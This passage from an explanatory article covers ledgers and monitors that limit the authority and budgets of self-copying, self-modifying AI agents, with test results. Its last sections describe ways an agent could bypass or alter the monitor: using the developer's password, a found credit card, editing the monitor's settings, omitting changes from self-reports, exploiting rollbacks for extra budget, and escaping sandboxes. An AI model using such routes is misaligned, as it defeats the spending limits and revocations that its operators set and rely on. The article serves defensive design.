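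Each version's record lists all its ancestors. When an operator revokes an ancestor, the ledger rejects every new request from its descendants, including any that were offline at the time. The operator doesn't have to find and stop each running copy, which could be difficult if an agent has been copying itself for weeks. The software can resume operating only under a new grant that doesn't derive from the revoked one.

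Restoring an earlier version of the agent raises a similar problem. Suppose an agent has spent 90 of its 100 units when the developer discovers a faulty skill and restores a copy saved when the agent had spent only 10. If the saved copy included the remaining budget, the agent would have 90 units again and could spend 180 in total. An agent that learned from this might treat rollbacks as a way to get more money.

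Zhu and Wang therefore treat the restored software as a new version with old contents. It needs a new approval and can spend only the 10 remaining units. The developer gets the old behavior back, but the ledger isn't part of the saved copy, so restoring that copy doesn't erase the record of what the agent has spent.

The ledger must also handle lost connections. An agent that gets no reply to a payment request may send it again. If the identifier and details are the same, the ledger returns the original receipt and doesn't charge the budget twice. If the agent has kept the identifier but changed the details, the ledger rejects the request.

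### What the ledger's tests establish

Zhu and Wang wrote 32 cases of their own, unrelated to the 32 in the comparison of monitors. The system should allow 14 of them and refuse 18. Their prototype decided all 32 correctly through each of two interfaces, for a total of 64 runs. They also worked out how simplified versions of other rules would have decided:

| Rule | Correct decisions out of 32 |
|---|---|
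| Authority lasts for the whole session | 14 |
| Any change to the software ends the authority | 18 |
| Revoking a delegation ends everything that depends on it | 23 |
| Each new version must stay under a fixed ceiling | 29 |
| Ledger | 32 |

The session rule allowed everything, and the rule against any change refused everything. The fixed ceiling failed in three cases, one with a copied budget and two in which a version relied on authority inherited from its ancestors. Zhu and Wang chose the mix of cases, so the low number of failures doesn't show that the ledger is only a small improvement. A developer whose agent never copies itself may have little use for a ledger, but a developer whose agent copies itself every day could run into the copied-budget problem constantly.

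To test crashes, Zhu and Wang stopped the program at 16 different points while it was saving a replacement. After every restart, exactly one version was in charge, the old one 12 times and the new one 4 times. When two successors competed to replace the same agent, exactly one won under all 32 orders of events that they tried. A separately written checker accepted the records of all 64 runs and rejected 28 records that the researchers had falsified.

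The tests are good evidence that the prototype follows its own rules and survives crashes at the points tested. The conflict tests ran one command at a time, so they don't cover simultaneous requests, and the crash tests don't cover a ledger spread over several servers.

Zhu and Wang also connected the prototype to two public systems for agents that change their own software, OurArk and the Darwin Gödel Machine. In each, after a changed version of the agent took over, the monitor refused a request from the old version. The researchers wrote the Darwin Gödel Machine's change themselves and didn't run its full evolutionary process. None of the tests involved an agent that chose to copy itself to get a bigger budget.

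### Ways around the monitor

Checks on effects, approvals and totals all depend on every protected action passing through the monitor. Zhu and Wang list this first among their ten assumptions, and their proofs don't cover actions that bypass the monitor.

An agent can have a way around the monitor for ordinary reasons. If the coding agent can read the developer's password for the release server, it can log in directly, so the monitor should hold the password instead. A permitted program can also act for the agent, as the university grading program did. An agent that finds a company credit card number in a file can spend money without the ledger recording it.

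People also make configuration mistakes, like the one that connected Claude to the internet during Anthropic's cybersecurity tests. A developer can look for such mistakes by logging in with the agent's account and trying to reach the release server by every available route. Blocking all network traffic that doesn't go through the monitor also helps, because a route nobody thought of will then fail and cause a complaint instead of working unnoticed.

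A very capable agent may break out of its sandbox, as OpenAI's models did, so a developer shouldn't assume the sandbox sends every action through the monitor.

### Ways to change the monitor

The other shared assumption is that the agent can't alter the monitor. Qin and colleagues require that the agent's learning components have no write access to the approved limits, the operator's stored signatures or the monitor's code. This is easy to get wrong on a developer's laptop, because the agent often runs under the developer's own account, which may also have permission to edit the monitor's settings. An agent that can't get a test to run might change those settings as an ordinary configuration fix, without aiming to escape control. Running the monitor under a separate account or on another machine makes such changes much harder.

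Qin and colleagues also recompute a hash of the approved limits each time the agent starts. This reveals any change to the limits, as long as nobody has tampered with the checking program. The ledger prototype checks that an agent and its approver have different declared controllers, but it doesn't verify signatures or the caller's identity. A company that used it would have to add both checks, or a program could pose as the approver.

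An agent can influence a monitor without changing any of its code. If Shajari's system relies on the agent to report changes in itself, the agent can keep its authority by leaving one out. Zhu and Wang partly address this by requiring evidence about a new version from someone the agent doesn't control, and by counting two approvers with the same controller as one, although an independent approver can still be wrong.

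People may weaken the monitor too. A monitor that blocks actions when it lacks information will stop every agent during an outage, and whoever is on call may switch it off to resume work. A company can prepare for this with an emergency override that allows only a few actions for a short time and that the agent can't trigger.
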